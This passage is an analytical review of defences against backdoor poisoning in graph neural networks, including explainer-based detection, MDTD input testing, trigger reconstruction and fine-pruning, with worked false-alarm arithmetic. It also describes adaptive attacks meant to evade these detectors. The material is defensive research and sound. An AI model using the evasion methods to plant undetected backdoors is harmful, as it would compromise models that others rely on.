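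A defender who can't recognise the trigger in the data can train a classifier on that data and examine what the classifier relies on. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* does this with GNNExplainer, which some attackers use to choose where to put a trigger.

GNNExplainer adjusts its node and edge weights, which lie between 0 and 1, step by step to reduce

$$L(y,\hat{y}^S) + \lambda\big(\lVert M^E\rVert + \lVert M^V\rVert + H(M^E) + H(M^V)\big)$$

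Here *L* is the error of the prediction on the weighted graph, and *M* with superscripts *E* and *V* stands for the edge and node weights. The next two terms penalise large explanations. The entropy terms *H* penalise weights near 0.5, so each node or edge ends up mostly included or mostly excluded. The nodes and edges with high weights form the explanatory subgraph.

In a backdoored classifier, this subgraph should be the trigger, but the researchers found that it often wasn't. In one molecule, the explainer kept all six trigger edges and only trigger nodes. In a protein, it kept both trigger and natural parts, and in a graph from DBLP, it kept the trigger's nodes but lost most of its edges. Two other explainers were similarly inconsistent. The researchers therefore calculated seven metrics for each graph.

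| Metric | What it measures | Expected value in a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | The highest class probability when the classifier sees only the explanatory subgraph | Higher |
| Explainability score | How much the prediction needs the subgraph, minus how much it needs the rest | Higher |
| Connectivity | How many of the subgraph's nodes have edges to one another in the original graph | Higher |
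| Degree variance | How unequal the node degrees are in the whole graph | Higher |
| Subgraph degree variance | How unequal they are in the explanatory subgraph | Higher |
| Elbow | The step at which the explainer's error falls most sharply | Earlier |
| Curvature | How much of the total fall in error has happened by that step | Higher |

Suppose a classifier gives a poisoned graph a 0.9 probability of being genuine. The probability drops to 0.2 when the explanatory subgraph is removed and to 0.85 when only that subgraph is kept. The explainability score subtracts the second change from the first, measuring each as the distance between probability vectors. With two classes, that distance is √2 times the change in probability, so the score is √2 × (0.7 − 0.05), or about 0.92. A clean graph whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.7 in both cases scores zero.

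The last two metrics rely on a strong trigger being easy for the explainer to find. With small triggers the pattern reverses, so the researchers measure how far both values are from the average for clean graphs.

To set the thresholds, the defender calculates all seven metrics on 50 clean graphs. A metric counts as positive if it lies beyond the upper or lower quartile of the clean values, depending on the expected direction. The method flags a graph if enough metrics are positive, and the researchers recommend requiring two.

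### Detection rates and false alarms

A quarter of clean values lie beyond each quartile threshold, so clean graphs will produce many positive metrics. If the seven metrics were independent, 87% of clean graphs would have at least one positive metric, 56% at least two and 24% at least three. The real metrics overlap, so the actual rates will differ, but the study does not report them.

It mainly reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged graphs that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned graphs that the method flags). F1 depends heavily on how common poisoned graphs are, and they seem to have been very common in the evaluation. When the rule requires all seven metrics, the method flags almost nothing, so its accuracy should be close to the share of clean graphs. That accuracy was 0.53 for random subgraphs with false labels, so about half of the graphs scored there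 must have been poisoned. For random subgraphs with true labels it was 0.13, so nearly nine in ten must have been poisoned.

The last column of the table gives an F1 estimate, based on this reasoning, for a detector that flags every graph. The other figures are averages for the recommended rule.

| Attack | F1 | Accuracy | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random subgraph | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
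| The same on the least important nodes | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Fixed motif | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Random subgraph, true labels | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| TRAP (tailored edge changes) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Tailored edges that evade the explainer | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The method clearly detects something in most of these attacks. But flagging everything would give a better F1 with true labels, and a slightly better one for motifs. The study's headline figure of 0.911 for random subgraphs is its best average for a single dataset, and the required number of metrics was chosen after the results were known.

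At a realistic poisoning rate, most flagged graphs would be clean. A detector that flags 80% of poisoned graphs and 20% of clean ones would roughly match the reported accuracy and F1 for the fixed random subgraph. On the 987 Twitter training graphs, it would flag 39 of the 49 poisoned graphs and about 188 clean ones, for an F1 of only 0.28. A company could still discard all 227 flagged graphs and train on the rest, but ten poisoned graphs would remain.

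Fixed triggers are not consistently easier to detect than tailored ones. Detection F1 is the same for the random subgraph and TRAP, although accuracy is higher for the random subgraph. F1 is lowest for the motif, probably because it has only three or four nodes, while the random triggers have up to 12 on most datasets. The method scores each graph separately, so it doesn't directly benefit when the same trigger appears in many graphs. Problems with GTA's source code prevented a planned test of that attack.

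The last attack in the table is designed specifically to evade the detection method. A generator adds edges one at a time, and the attacker runs a copy of GNNExplainer on a surrogate classifier to measure the weight of each new edge. The attacker trains the generator to reduce those weights, poisons the data with its edges, retrains the surrogate, and repeats the process. In a separate comparison, this attack succeeded 61% to 67% of the time, about as often as the random-subgraph attack. Training the generator to evade the explainer therefore had little effect on the success rate, but it lowered detection only moderately.

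A stronger attacker could target all seven metrics instead of only the edge weights. An attacker who wants to keep a fixed trigger could generate many candidates and use the one that produces the fewest positive metrics on a surrogate model. The study tests neither.

This defence requires full access to the trained GNN, because GNNExplainer adjusts its weights using the model's gradients. It needs only a modest amount of clean data. With 20 clean graphs instead of 50, the average F1 for random subgraphs was 0.76.

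### Testing each graph before classifying it

A company that downloads a finished model may never see the poisoned training data, but it can still test the graphs that users submit. *MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test based on the idea that a trigger pushes an input far from the decision boundary, which is where the predicted label changes.

For each graph, the defender estimates the smallest change to the node features that would change the label. One version uses a single step in the direction that increases the model's error fastest, and a slower version takes several small steps. The defender does the same for 100 to 500 clean graphs and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their distances. The test flags a graph with distance δ if

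$$|\delta-\mu| > \alpha\sigma$$

α sets the false-alarm rate. If clean distances follow a normal distribution, α = 1.44 gives a rate of 15%, the target in the graph experiments. If those distances had a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the test would flag any distance below 0.128 or above 0.272.

Rajabi and colleagues tested this on graphs with GTA's tailored triggers. The table shows the results for the slower version.

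| Dataset | Triggers detected | Clean graphs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 96.3% | 12.9% |
| Windows programs | 100% | 7.9% |
| Toxicant | 100% | 12.8% |
| COLLAB | 100% | 0% |

The single-step version detected only 25.1% of the triggers on Toxicant, so detection depends heavily on the quality of the distance estimate. The sample of Windows programs seems small. The 7.9% false-alarm rate matches three false alarms among 38 clean programs, and if those were the counts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 21%.

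Even a test with good detection rates would produce mostly false alarms if few users are attackers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submitted molecules carry a trigger. At its rates on the AIDS dataset, the test would catch 96 of them and wrongly flag about 1,275 clean ones.

These results do not show how well the test would detect a fixed random subgraph. GTA rewrites the node features that the test uses to measure distance, and it optimises its triggers to have a strong effect. The original attack changes only edges and affects the classifier less. Many of the triggered graphs that it gets misclassified might lie close to the boundary, where clean graphs also lie.

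Rajabi and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the test. Such an attacker could train the model on noisy inputs so that clean graphs also end up far from the boundary. On the AIDS dataset, enough noise to affect the test reduced clean accuracy to 47.8%, which a user would notice. The attack still succeeded 92.6% of the time, and the test remained effective.

An attacker can also bring triggered inputs closer to the boundary by giving some poisoned examples their true label. The researchers tried this only on images. With a white square as the trigger and true labels on half of the poisoned images, the attack succeeded 71% of the time. The test's combined score for detection and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.77 to 0.16. The researchers call the attack impractical because it succeeds less often, but 71% is close to the rates that Zhang and colleagues reported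 for their attack on graphs. The test remained much more effective against the other five image triggers.

For graphs, the defender needs the model's gradients. Rajabi and colleagues have a version for images that uses only the model's outputs, but they found no suitable equivalent for graphs.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse, a defence for image classifiers, looks for backdoors using only clean inputs. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign clean inputs from the other classes to that class. A planted trigger provides a shortcut to the target class, so that class should need an unusually small change.

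Graph Backdoor, which introduced GTA, adapted this idea to graphs. It scored each candidate trigger by summing the differences between the features of its nodes and those of the nodes it replaced, including features that describe the edges. It then searched for the lowest-scoring trigger that changed the label, using 100 clean graphs from each of the two Toxicant classes and the public GNN pre-trained on ChEMBL.

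They examined a clean GNN and three GNNs backdoored with GTA or one of its two universal triggers. For each model, they tested the hypothesis that graphs need less change to be classified as the target class than as the other class, as should be the case after a backdoor attack. A small p-value is evidence against this hypothesis, so it suggests that the model is clean.

| What the search may adapt to each graph | Clean GNN | Universal, complete | Universal, optimised | GTA |
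|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 | 0.18 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Features | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Features and edges | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 | 0.084 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Both universal triggers stand out from the clean model in every row, while GTA does not. This is the clearest evidence that using one trigger for every graph makes a backdoor easier to find. The search has only one pattern to find when the trigger is universal, whereas GTA's model has a different shortcut for each graph.

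Letting the search adapt its trigger did not expose GTA either, probably because tailored changes can fool clean models too. The more freely the search can adapt, the more it turns up ordinary adversarial examples, which are easy to find in any model.

By the same reasoning, an attacker probably can't evade this defence just by drawing a new random subgraph for every graph. The Twitter classifier responded to whatever those subgraphs had in common, so many single subgraphs would probably work as a shortcut, and the search would not need to recover the attacker's exact trigger. But the experiment covers only triggers with optimised features, and nobody seems to have run it on a model poisoned with the original edge-only attack.

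False alarms are a serious problem with only two classes. In the clean GNN, the p-values are strong evidence against the target class being easier to reach, which suggests that the other class is easier. A defender who doesn't know the target label would test both classes and might conclude that the clean model has a backdoor in the other one. The defender could learn what difference is normal from a clean model trained for the same task, but a company that has one may not need the suspect model. The experiment also includes only one model of each kind, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

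### Removing inactive neurons

Fine-pruning, which Khan and colleagues tried on BadImplant, doesn't require finding the trigger. The defender removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, stops when accuracy starts to fall, and then trains the model further to recover some of the lost accuracy.

Pruning assumes that the backdoor has its own neurons. Suppose three neurons have average activities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.01 on clean graphs, and the third rises to 1.5 when the trigger is present. Removing the third neuron disables the backdoor and barely affects other predictions. But if the trigger works by raising the second neuron from 0.4 to 1.2, pruning can't stop the attack without removing a neuron that the classifier needs for clean graphs.

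A fixed subgraph could easily produce the second situation. If the model recognises the trigger by a shift in node degrees, it may use the same neurons that process the degrees of ordinary graphs. This might help explain why pruning could not remove BadImplant's backdoors without making the classifier useless.

Fine-pruning needs clean training data and permission to change the model's weights. It doesn't test whether a model has a backdoor, so it can't produce false positives, but a company that applies it to every model it receives will also reduce the accuracy of the clean ones.
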